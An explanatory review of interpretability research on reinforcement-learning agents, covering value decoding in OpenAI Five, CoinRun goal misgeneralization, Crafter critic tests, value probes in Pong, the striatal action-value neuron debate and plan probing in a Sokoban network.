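Value can almost always be decoded from a shared trunk, so the open question is whether the policy uses it. Researchers have looked more closely at two game-playing agents with shared trunks. One is OpenAI Five, from 2019, where researchers decoded the agent's chance of winning and many specific future events from its memory. The other is a later and much smaller agent trained on the Procgen game CoinRun, where researchers compared the states the critic rated highly with the places the policy went.

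### The network behind OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. Players also collect gold, buy equipment, kill opposing characters and destroy defensive towers. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI used PPO to train an agent for this game over ten months, mostly by playing against itself. In April 2019 the agent beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none.

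Each of the five characters had its own copy of the same network. About 7.5 times per second, the network received some 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game, such as each unit's position and health. It condensed them into a single vector and passed this to an LSTM (long short-term memory), a layer that carries an internal state from one step to the next. The LSTM had 4,096 units and contained most of the network's parameters. The action outputs and the value output both took the LSTM's state as input, and the value output was a single linear layer. Berner and colleagues state that the policy and the value function "share a network and share gradients".

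So the value estimate was a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers that were also available to the action outputs, and a linear probe would have recovered it easily.

The critic probably also helped bring long-range information into the LSTM. The final discount factor was about 0.99984, so a reward 14 minutes away still counted for 37% of its full value, but gradients flowed back through the LSTM for only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. The critic can bridge this gap because its training targets include its own later estimates. Once it has learned that a situation usually leads to a win, the high value of that situation becomes part of the target for the moments before it, and so on back through the game.

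### Decoding future events from the LSTM

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, wanted to know what had taken the place of explicit plans in an agent that chose one small action at a time. They suspected that the LSTM's state held information about what the agent would do later. To test this they trained small multi-layer networks, which they called Hidden State Decoders, to predict future events from that state. The targets included:

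- future gold, and the rewards and penalties from kills and deaths
- the places on the map that a character would reach
- the enemy buildings that a character would help to destroy, and the allied buildings that the enemy would destroy
- the probability of winning the game

The difficulty was in obtaining labels. OpenAI Five learned from slices of 256 steps, or 34 seconds, which the training system used without waiting for the game to finish. If a tower fell a minute later, nothing in the slice recorded it. Raiman and colleagues solved this in the way that critics do, by letting the decoder's later predictions serve as labels for earlier moments. Working backwards through a slice, they computed the label yₜ from the next label and from xₜ, which records what happened at that step:

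yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ) for events such as the fall of a tower

yₜ = xₜ + γyₜ₊₁ for rewards such as gold

At the end of the slice, where there is no next label, they used the decoder's own prediction. The decay factor γ was 1 − 1/900, a horizon of two minutes. Suppose a tower will fall 60 seconds, or 450 steps, after the start of a slice. The correct label at the start is γ⁴⁵⁰, or 0.61. The slice ends 26 seconds before the tower falls, and a well-trained decoder would predict about 0.81 there. Discounting that prediction over the slice's 256 steps multiplies it by 0.75, giving 0.61 again. Early in training the decoder could learn only about events inside a slice, but as its predictions at the boundaries improved, they became usable labels for the preceding slices.

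The win-probability predictor worked the same way, but without the decay. The label for the last slice of a game was 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, and the label for every other slice was the predictor's output at the end of that slice. In effect, each decoder was another critic with its own definition of reward.

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games, after using 4,000 other games to choose the threshold above which an output counted as a prediction that a building would fall. They measured recall, the share of actual events that the decoder predicted, and the F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms. For buildings that the agent's own team would destroy, both scores peaked around version 10,000 of the network. For buildings that the enemy would destroy, they kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. Decoders on later versions also made their first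 correct predictions further ahead of the event.

In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted that OpenAI Five would attack the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. By then the predictions included towers inside the enemy base, and the team attacked those 29 seconds later. In the second game, an enemy character came back to defend a tower, and the decoders stopped predicting that the attack would continue. Raiman and colleagues concluded from such cases that OpenAI Five planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

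The win-probability estimate plausibly tracked the first game. It fell after about 5 minutes, when the human team killed three characters in quick succession, and reached 95% after about 18 minutes, when OpenAI Five did the same to the humans. Berner and colleagues also replayed this game to successive versions of a second agent trained separately from scratch. As training progressed, its estimates converged on those of the agent that had played the match.

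OpenAI used some of these predictions in play through hand-written programs, without involving the policy's action outputs. Because games differ at the start mainly in which characters each team has, OpenAI computed the win probability for all 4,900,896 possible line-ups from its pool of 17 characters, and a conventional search program used the results to pick the team. When the human side made its first choice in the first game against OG, the estimated win probability rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. Another program used a prediction of each character's final wealth to decide which character should buy the items that the whole team needed.

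### How much the decoders reveal about the policy

Many of the decoders' targets were parts of the return that the critic was already learning to predict. OpenAI's reward function gave 5 for a win, between 2.25 and 4.5 for each tower and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and deducted 1 when a character died. It also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so losing a tower lowered the agent's reward. A critic that estimates the sum of these terms benefits from features that predict each of them, and its gradients shaped the LSTM throughout training.

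This doesn't account for all the detail. The total depends little on which of several similar towers will fall, but the decoders predicted which buildings would fall and which characters would take part. In one episode of the first OG game, two characters approached a tower, and the predicted chance that they would help to destroy it rose. Human players drove them off, and the predictions dropped to zero. Half a minute later, minor units that no player controls destroyed the tower. The predictions evidently reflected the two characters' part in the attack as well as whether the tower would fall. A policy needs some of the same information to keep five characters moving towards a common target, so the policy's own training could have led the network to encode it.

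Another OpenAI agent would have helped to separate these sources. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded it only for winning or losing, and it still learned to beat a hand-coded opponent consistently. Decoders fitted to this agent could have shown whether predictions about towers and gold emerge when neither earns any reward. The agent also had a critic, but Berner and colleagues trained that critic to predict only the result of the game.

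Training the win-probability predictor also changed the network, so the predictor was not a pure probe. For what Berner and colleagues call historical reasons, it passed gradients into the LSTM with a very small weight. This pushed the agent slightly toward making its chance of winning easy to read from the LSTM. The other predictors used a stop-gradient, so training them did not affect the network.

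Raiman and colleagues do not report fitting a decoder to the raw observations, current or earlier. This is a serious gap, because the observations included the recent health of every visible building, the position of every visible character and the time since the game began. A multi-layer decoder could predict a good deal from these inputs alone. For example, characters gathered beside a damaged tower will probably attack it, and someone watching the game could often predict this.

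The comparison also lacks an untrained network, which is needed to tell what training contributed. In a small experiment reported in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up an object, using one network for the actor and the critic. Some agents received camera images, and others received compressed codes of those images from a separate, previously trained network. McInroe and colleagues plotted the activations that fed the two outputs and coloured each point by its reward. With compressed codes, a network with random weights placed states with similar rewards near each other, much as the trained network did, but with raw images the random network showed no such order. They judged the plots by eye and looked at immediate reward, not return, but the same effect could occur in any agent with well-organized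 inputs. This includes OpenAI Five, whose engineers had replaced the screen with lists of positions, health values and timers.

The improvement between versions does not fill this gap, even though the early versions had learned little. The decoders trained alongside the agent, so an early version's decoder had also trained for less time. The agent's style of play changed during training too, which could make its attacks easier or harder to predict regardless of what the LSTM contained.

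Nobody changed the LSTM's state to see whether the characters would turn towards another tower. Without such an intervention, the results don't justify calling this "planning". A train's position and speed predict where it will be in a minute, although the train has no plan. Similarly, an agent with reliable habits could pass through states that predict an attack without representing the attack as an aim.

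### CoinRun: the critic's wall and the policy's direction

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran competently to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Agents ignored the coin much less often when 2% of their training levels had randomly placed coins.

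The agents could have learned to head for the wall or to move right. Both led to the same behavior in training, because each level ended at the wall. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the experiments, points out that the critic could also have learned something different from the policy, because the agent doesn't use its value estimate to choose actions.

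To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, and compared the critic's estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also calculated which pixels most affected the estimate, and the wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

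Pixel-level evidence is less secure than the comparison of images. jbkjr and Langosco had tried similar tools on an existing CoinRun agent and found that its value estimate seemed to respond positively to the coin in ordinary levels, but generally not when the coin had moved. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on those tools, replied that this agent had trained on an older version of the game with slightly different graphics. The test levels were therefore less familiar to the agent than the experimenters had realized, and the coin's position alone might not explain the change in its response.

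To test whether the agent was seeking the wall or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, so the character could walk through it. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the character was just left of the wall, where the coin used to be, and was lower once the character had passed through. An agent that sought the states its critic valued most would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through.

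The actor and the critic shared their image-processing layers. Langosco and colleagues describe the two as feedforward networks "on top of a shared residual convolutional network", but don't give the number of layers in each. If these agents followed the usual Procgen design, with a single linear layer for value, the value estimate that peaked at the wall was a weighted sum of the same features that the policy's output received. If the output networks were deeper, the estimate would have depended on those features a little less directly, but the critic's loss would still have shaped the shared features.

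This is the clearest case so far of a policy that had a value estimate available and did not follow it. It agrees with the point about shared trunks in Procgen, where features that predict return need not affect the choice of action. The stronger evidence comes after the first step through the wall, when the value had fallen and the policy still did not turn back. The first step is weaker evidence because, in training, a character standing beside the wall had the coin next to it, and moving right was often the way to collect it. An agent with accurate action values for the training levels could also have pressed right at that moment.

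A value estimate for the current state would also not have been enough for the agent to turn back. It would have needed to predict that stepping left would lead to a higher-value state, or to have learned action values that reflect this. PPO trains neither ability directly, and no training level gave the agent experience beyond the wall. The network had no memory and saw only one image at a time, so it could not detect that its estimate had just dropped. The result rules out a policy that steers towards the states to which its critic assigns the highest values. Langosco and colleagues changed the level and not the activations, so the result doesn't show whether the estimate affects smaller decisions, such as how much risk to take near an enemy.

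An agent's critic may therefore not reveal the agent's aims. Here the critic's estimates suggested that the goal was the wall, while the policy's behaviour suggested that it was to move in a particular direction, and neither suggested that it was the coin. Langosco and colleagues add that a policy might pursue the wrong goal even when its critic has learned the true value function.

### What a Crafter critic had learned

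Engineers may lose a good deal of knowledge when they discard the critic. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, examined this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures while keeping up its food, water and energy. There are 22 achievements, ending with mining a diamond, and the player receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each one in an episode. It also receives 0.1 for each point of health it gains and loses 0.1 for each point it loses.

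Naderi and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 10 billion steps and recorded 10,000 episodes. They then edited single features of the recorded observations, such as removing a tool from the inventory, and compared the critic's estimates for the edited versions. For each edit, they wrote down beforehand which version should be worth the most under the rules of the game. The last column below gives the success rate of a critic that orders the versions at random.

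| What they edited | Expected result | Critic agreed | Random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe | Highest value with both present | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe | Highest value with both present | 87.7% | 25% |
| Ripeness of a plant | Higher value when ripe | 99.3% | 50% |
| Inventories from early and late in an episode | Late inventory lowers the value of both scenes | 89.1% | 25% |
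| Visible water | Adds most when water and health are low | 82.3% | under 25% |
| Visible cow | Adds most when food and health are low | 83.2% | under 25% |

The diamond test is the most informative. A player can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, and the critic usually gave the highest value to the version with both a diamond and the pickaxe. If it had merely associated diamonds with reward, a diamond would have raised its estimate with or without the pickaxe. The result is more impressive because having more items otherwise tended to lower the estimate. The game rewards each achievement only once, so a full inventory means that few rewards remain, and the critic, which had no memory of the episode, appears to have used the inventory to measure progress.

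Naderi and colleagues describe this knowledge as an implicit world model, meaning that the critic has internalized how the game works, but the tests support a narrower claim. A network can learn that a diamond together with an iron pickaxe tends to precede reward without representing what mining does to the world. The test states also came from the moment just before a successful collection, when the agent was already facing the diamond, so they don't show whether the critic could estimate the value of a distant one. The approach failed with common stone. The critic typically assigned stone a lower value when the agent had the wooden pickaxe needed to mine it than when it didn't, apparently because the inventory effect was stronger.

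The same agent shows how a critic's estimates can shape the behavior a policy learns. In 69.0% of the recorded episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava. Dying this way carried no penalty, whereas starvation or thirst would have drained its health, with a penalty of 0.1 for each point lost. Regaining a point later earned 0.1 back, but discounting made that reward worth less than the earlier penalty. With γ = 0.99, losing a point now and regaining it 20 steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.82, or −0.018. Of the states just before the agent entered the lava, 99.2% had food, water or energy at 2 or below, out of a maximum of 9, and 71.8% had a negative estimate from the critic.

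PPO's updates can produce this behaviour even if the policy isn't reading the value estimate. Suppose the critic's estimate for a state is −0.3. Walking into lava ends the episode with a return of 0, so its advantage is 0 − (−0.3) = +0.3, and the update makes it more likely. After enough updates, the policy can have learned to enter lava when supplies are low and the inventory is full. Another agent, which Naderi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, did not behave this way and was more successful at the two hardest achievements.

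### What disappears with the critic

The loss would be greatest if the Crafter agent's policy and critic were separate networks, because the policy would then keep only what it had learned from its own training.

That would probably still include much of what the tests examined. To play well, the policy must try to mine a diamond when it has the right pickaxe and look for water when it is thirsty. But it needs these facts only to choose an action. The critic can also estimate how much two situations differ in value, even if the agent never chooses between them. For the same scene with a ripe and an unripe plant, the difference averaged 0.65. The policy's task doesn't require that estimate. As Raileanu and Fergus argued, estimating value accurately takes more information than choosing the best action.

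Some designs give the critic information that the policy never receives. Liu and colleagues gave the critic the terrain's identity in their walking-robot experiments and the level's identity in all 16 Procgen games. Average return on CoinRun rose from 5.76 with an ordinary critic to 6.80 with a critic that had a separate output for each level. Since a coin is worth 10, this corresponds to solving about 68% of levels instead of 58%. In 11 of the 16 games, the critics given the level's identity also ended training with smaller prediction errors. The deployed policy keeps the improved behaviour and runs without the level labels that the critic used to make its estimates.

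Naderi and colleagues tested only the critic's output, not the policy's activations. Fitting a probe to predict return from those activations, then repeating the edits with the diamond and the pickaxe, would show how much of what the critic encodes is also encoded in the policy.

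## Value probes on policy learners: Pong agents and striatal neurons

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues fitted value probes to both the policy and the critic of an agent that plays Pong, a two-player paddle game. They trained several agents with PPO, mostly through self-play, and focused on the most capable one whose policy and critic had separate image-processing networks. They expected to find value in both networks because they thought a policy would probably need to represent value internally to choose an action.

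Neuroscientists have argued for years over a similar question, whether neurons in rats, mice and monkeys encode the values of actions. They have found two ways a network can appear to encode value when it does not, and both can affect probes on artificial policies.

### A probe that uses the zero-sum rule

An ordinary probe needs labels, such as the returns that followed each state. The alternative is to search for a feature that obeys the same rules as the quantity of interest. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did this for truth in a method they called contrast-consistent search. They gave a language model the same question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe to output the probability that each version was true. The two probabilities, p₊ and p₋, should add up to 1, so the training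 loss contains the term

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]²

A probe that always outputs 0.5 also satisfies this rule, so a second term penalizes unconfident answers. Hänni, who later worked on the Pong study, proposed extending the approach to other concepts by writing down the relations a concept must satisfy and searching a network for features that satisfy them.

Pong offers a simple relation of this kind. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the values of any moment to the two players must sum to zero. Dumas and colleagues trained their probe as follows:

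1. Let two agents play each other, and record every moment from both players' perspectives.
2. Run both views through the network under study and save the activations at one layer.
3. Train a probe that turns the activations for each view into a number, with a penalty if the two numbers for one moment do not sum to zero.
4. Add a second penalty, with an adjustable weight, to rule out the trivial solution in which every output is zero.

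For example, outputs of 0.6 and −0.6 satisfy the rule, but 0.6 and −0.2 do not. For comparison, they trained supervised probes using the critic's outputs as labels.

### Ball position instead of value

The unsupervised probe had some success in the critic's late layers for some choices of the second penalty. In the policy network, its output instead tracked which side the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching. Changing the second penalty's weight did not help much. The same two features also dominated the middle layers.

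When the ball is near one player, it is far from the other, so a feature that equals +1 for "near" and −1 for "far" always sums to zero across the two players. This feature may achieve a lower loss than the critic's value estimate does. The critic was poor and predicted mostly even values until the ball had passed the agent. A probe that reproduced those predictions would output numbers close to zero for most of the game, which the second penalty discourages.

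Many other features would also satisfy the zero-sum rule. Any quantity computed from a player's view of the screen, minus the same quantity computed from the opponent's view, changes sign when the players swap places. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, similarly proved that arbitrary features satisfy the original method's consistency rule. In their experiments, the probes predicted whatever feature was most prominent in the activations. Hänni had noted a related difficulty with searching for an agent's utilities, since the relations that utilities satisfy also hold for the expected value of any random variable.

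One remedy is to remove the prominent features before training the probe. Burns and colleagues normalized the "yes" and "no" activations separately so that the probe could not simply detect which word came last. Dumas and colleagues tried to adapt this step to Pong but never tested their version thoroughly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a later method that averages the two activations in each pair, groups the pairs by these averages and normalizes each group separately. This removes distracting features common to both members of a pair, but it probably would not remove the ball's side, because the average of the two players' views is the same whichever player has the ball, and so the grouping cannot depend on it. A researcher would have to specify the ball's position by hand, which Dumas and colleagues thought might be feasible in Pong but difficult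 in more complex games.

The supervised probe did recover value from the policy's last layer. This is weak evidence that the policy estimates value, because the labels came from a critic whose output mostly changed once the ball had passed. A policy that tracks the ball to hit it has the information needed to predict that change. Dumas and colleagues presented the results as animations and did not score how well any probe matched the critic's output or the actual return. They list this as a gap, along with the poor critic and the shared-trunk agents they trained but did not examine. They also report no probe on the raw screen or on an untrained network.

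A reader of their report suggested testing the probe by editing the game so that the paddle misses the ball by a growing distance. The ball's side and direction would stay the same while the expected return fell, so only a probe that tracks value should change its output.

### Decoding actions from a critic

Poupart (2025), in *TDHook*, ran the reverse experiment, testing whether the critic encodes the policy's actions. A PPO agent balanced two linked poles on a moving cart. Its policy and critic were separate networks, each with six hidden layers of 32 units. Poupart fitted a linear probe at each layer of both networks to predict the agent's action, and compared the results with those of a probe on the raw observations.

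As expected, the policy's layers predicted the action best. The critic does not choose actions and was trained only to predict return, but its layers also predicted the action better than the raw observations did, except for the last few, where the probe overfitted its training data.

The likely explanation is that the best push on the cart and the expected return both depend on the same angles and speeds, in ways that a weighted sum of the observations captures poorly. A network that combines those inputs nonlinearly to predict one quantity will often make the other easier to decode. Random layers might do the same, but Poupart did not test an untrained network. Likewise, a value probe on a policy may outperform one on the raw observations because of processing unrelated to estimating return.

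### The standard test for action-value neurons

The striatum, a region deep in the brain, is important for learning from reward. By 2018, many neuroscientists accepted that some of its neurons represent action values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) argued in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* that the evidence did not establish this.

In a typical experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two actions, each of which pays a reward with some probability. The probabilities stay fixed for a block of trials and then change. Researchers usually model the animal as a Q-learner, which updates its estimate for the chosen action after each trial:

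Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

Here R is 1 for a reward and 0 otherwise. With a learning rate α of 0.1, a reward raises an estimate of 0.5 to 0.55. The model's probability of choosing action 1 is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q₁ − Q₂)))

where β controls how strongly it favours the action with the higher estimate. Researchers find the α and β that best fit the animal's choices, which gives them Q₁ and Q₂ for every trial. They then test whether a neuron's activity is related to each of these. If it has a statistically significant relationship with exactly one, the neuron counts as an action-value neuron. Several prominent studies used such methods and classified between 10% and 40% of striatal neurons this way, depending on the significance threshold.

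### Neurons that only drift

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk, changing by a small random amount on each trial. They paired each neuron with the action values from an unrelated simulated session. The standard test classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, when chance should have produced about 10%. The test also classified only 42% of simulated neurons that did encode an action value, because noise hid the relationship in the others.

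Real neurons gave similar results. When paired with action values from the same simulations, 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats passed the test.

The test treats each trial as independent evidence, but learned values change slowly, and so do many firing rates. In a session of 170 trials, each may rise and fall only a few times, and two such curves often correlate by chance. Running more trials does not solve the problem, because a test that assumes independence also becomes easier to pass as the number of trials grows. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the share of false positives did not fall. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* calls these chance matches "nonsense correlations". According to *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*,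 they can occur even when researchers cross-validate a decoder properly.

The activations of an artificial network with memory can change slowly even though there are no electrodes to shift during a recording, and the return can change slowly too. Testing a probe on new episodes guards against chance correlations between the two within an episode, but not against a trend that all episodes share. For example, if every episode lasts about 100 steps and pays a reward at the end, the discounted return rises steadily as the end approaches, and a unit that only counts steps will predict it well even in new episodes.

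### A REINFORCE learner that passes the test

The second problem bears more directly on policies without critics. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that uses REINFORCE and stores a single number, W. It chooses action 1 with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−W)) and then updates W by

ΔW = α(2R − 1)(a − P)

where a is 1 if it chose action 1 and 0 if it chose action 2. A reward makes the chosen action more likely and a missing reward makes it less likely. The learner never predicts its reward.

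If the two actions pay with probabilities p₁ and p₂, averaging the update over both actions and their outcomes gives

average ΔW = 2αP(1 − P)(p₁ − p₂)

For a given P, the average change in W depends only on the difference between the two reward probabilities. It is therefore the same in the block with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 as in the block with 0.5 and 0.1, although the first block is much more rewarding. The learner still came to prefer the better action in each block, and finished all four blocks in 228 trials on average.

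Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then analysed this learner as if it were an animal. They fitted the Q-learning model to its choices, which produced action values that the learner had never computed. They also simulated neurons whose firing rates varied linearly with P. The standard test classified 38% of these policy neurons as action-value neurons.

P rises with Q₁ and falls with Q₂, so a policy neuron's activity is related to both. Because spike counts are noisy, often only one of the two relationships reaches statistical significance, and the other is wrongly taken to be absent. Some earlier studies tried to exclude policy neurons by adding the animal's actual choice to the analysis, but here that reduced the share only from 38% to 36%.

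The simulation also shows that a learner can improve without estimating value. But this learner faced one situation with two actions, so the result is weak evidence about whether a large network in a complex environment would do the same.

### Two remedies and what they cost

To deal with drift, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron's activity with the action values from many sessions. If a neuron encodes action values, its activity should match the values from its own session better than those from other sessions.

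To separate value from policy, they proposed randomly mixing trials with different reward probabilities and marking each type with a colour. Once the animal has learned the colours, researchers test whether each neuron's activity correlates with the sum and the difference of the two reward probabilities, which are uncorrelated with each other if the two probabilities vary equally. A policy neuron's activity should correlate only with the difference, while that of a neuron encoding the value of one action should correlate with both. The test works because the same choice probabilities can occur with high or low action values, as in the example of the two states worth about 10 and 1.

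The table shows the share of simulated neurons that each test classified as action-value neurons.

| Test | True action-value neurons | Random-walk neurons | Policy neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 42% | 42% | 38% |
| Comparison with other sessions | 29% | about 10% (chance level) | not designed for these |
| Mixed trials, sum and difference | 32% | 0.2% | 5% |

When they applied the comparison with other sessions to existing recordings from rats, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. They concluded that action values in the striatum remained unproven, not that the striatum lacks them.

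The journal's reviewers raised several objections to Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's argument. The comparison misses about 70% of true action-value neurons, so a low count is weak evidence that such neurons are absent. The rat recordings came from the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum, where the original researchers had found little coding of action values.

Another objection was that the category of "policy neuron" was too narrow. Many learners without action values store a separate strength for each action and turn these strengths into probabilities only when they choose. A neuron that encodes one action's strength could look much like an action-value neuron. The objection also applies to artificial policies, whose output layer typically computes such a score for each action.

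### Later evidence for value in the brain

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, defended the earlier findings by reanalysing their own recordings from 27 rats. They used the comparison with other sessions and three further tests for drift. In one, they compared the neurons' activity with choices simulated by a learning model. In the other two, they broke each neuron's activity into slow and fast fluctuations and randomly shifted their timing, which produced a record that drifts as much as the original but has no connection to the task.

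All four tests kept false positives near the expected 5% on simulated neurons unrelated to value. The three additional tests detected significant numbers of action-value neurons in the real recordings from every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The comparison with other sessions detected somewhat fewer, but still a significant number in several areas. Shin and colleagues argue that this comparison was too strict for their data because the blocks followed a similar pattern in every session, which made the action values from different days resemble each other.

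They also found that activity in the rat brain generally followed the sum of the two action values more strongly than the difference. Choice probability alone would not produce this pattern, which suggests that these areas carry information about how much reward to expect overall. That is closer to V than to the value of a particular action. Reviewers of the paper by Shin and colleagues found the evidence on drift convincing but doubted that anyone could cleanly separate policy from value in such data. The sum and difference are both combinations of the two action values, and a single neuron may respond to any mixture of them.

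More recent work leaves the same gap. Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, trained mice to turn a wheel left or right to receive stimulation of their dopamine neurons. Of 5,109 neurons recorded across the striatum, 20.2% were significantly related to action values in a test that accounted for slow drift, so drift is unlikely to explain the result. But a REINFORCE model and an actor-critic model fitted the animals' choices about as well as Q-learning did, and all the models produced similar decision variables from trial to trial. The results could therefore also reflect a policy learned without action values.

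### Controls for artificial policies

We should expect some correlation with value in any learner whose behaviour improves. As training makes better actions more likely, the action probabilities and the activations that produce them come to reflect which action yields more reward. A probe can detect this relationship even if nothing in the network represents expected return.

Researchers who study artificial agents can check for this more easily than neuroscientists, because they know the exact action probabilities at every step. They can predict the return from those probabilities alone and see whether adding the hidden activations improves the prediction. For the REINFORCE learner, adding the activations would not help, because P and W contain the same information.

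One of the reviewers of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggested a more direct test. Suppose an animal chooses between options A and B in proportion to their rewards:

| Value of A | Value of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% |

A neuron that encodes the value of A should be twice as active in the first case as in the other two. One that encodes the probability of choosing A should respond equally in the first two cases. The equivalent for an artificial policy is a set of states with the same action probabilities but different expected returns. The researcher should fit the probe on other states before testing it on these. Otherwise, if a colour marks each case, a probe with many inputs could learn a separate number for each colour.

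The comparison with other sessions can also be applied to artificial agents. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* uses it to test whether neural activity predicts behaviour in the same session better than behaviour in another session, without assuming that trials are independent. With an agent, one can pair the activations from each episode with the returns from another. The unit that counts steps would predict both sets of returns about equally well, which would distinguish it from a unit that encodes expected return.

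Changing the activations doesn't remove the policy confound unless the predicted effect is specific to value. Stimulating striatal neurons alters animals' choices, and some researchers interpreted this in terms of action values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein point out that stimulation would also alter choices if the neurons encoded only the policy. Likewise, adding a probe's value direction to a Pong agent's activations might move the paddle only because that direction also affects the score for "up".

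## A Sokoban network that weighs its own plans

In the Pong and striatum studies, researchers found signals that correlated with value but had to infer what those signals did. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is easier to study because researchers have traced much of its decision process through individual weights. The network's activations represent routes for the boxes, and the strength of each route's representation helps determine which one the network follows. The policy uses these strengths as an internal evaluation, but they differ from expected return in several ways.

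### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid of floor and walls and has to push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square, but the player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The version used here has a playable area of 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. The reward is -0.1 for each step, +1 for putting a box on a target, -1 for pushing it off again, and +10 for completing the level.

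Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). Like the LSTM in OpenAI Five, it carries an internal state from one step to the next. This state is a stack of grids, called channels, that match the layout of the board. The network updates each square of a channel from the squares around it, using the same weights for every square. Later researchers mostly examined a version with three layers of 32 channels, which runs through all three layers three times before each move.

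Guez and colleagues used "model-free" training, in which no part of the program is designed to predict how the board will change or to search through possible moves. The network had to learn any planning procedure through ordinary training. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated this training with an actor-critic method for 2 billion steps. Their network solved 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels. Showing it the first image several times before it had to move, which gave it six extra steps of computation, raised that figure by 4.7 percentage points.

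### Reading the plan square by square

Improving with extra time suggests planning but doesn't establish it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself in a DRC that they had trained for 250 million steps. They expected the network to store it locally, with each square's activations describing what would happen on that square. For every square they defined two quantities:

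- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Each label can be up, down, left, right or never, and the correct one depends on what the agent does later. Bush and colleagues fitted linear probes that took only the 32 activations at one square as input, so each probe had just 160 weights. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the four directions for linear probes on the network's second layer and on the raw observation.

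| Input to the probe | Box pushes | Agent's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the square | 0.91–0.93 | 0.82–0.83 |
| Observation of the square | 0–0.31 | 0–0.23 |
| Observation of the square and its eight neighbours | 0.40–0.42 | 0.33–0.35 |

The comparison somewhat favours the network, since the activations at a square can include information from the whole board, while the control uses only a small part of it. But a weighted sum of the raw board is unlikely to solve a Sokoban puzzle, and the probes predicted moves far in advance. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

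Bush and colleagues also held the agent in place for five steps and found that, over those 15 rounds of computation, the decoded plan became a better prediction of its later behaviour. They then built levels with a box and a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns a reward of 1 immediately but seals the corridor, so the agent can no longer earn the 10 for completing the level. The agent solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. In the examples they examined, the agent first planned the greedy push, then changed its plan once a planned route had extended back from the far end to the entrance.

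### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. While it played, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level using the long route.

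| Layer changed | Long walk, probe vectors | Long walk, random vectors | Long push, probe vectors | Long push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

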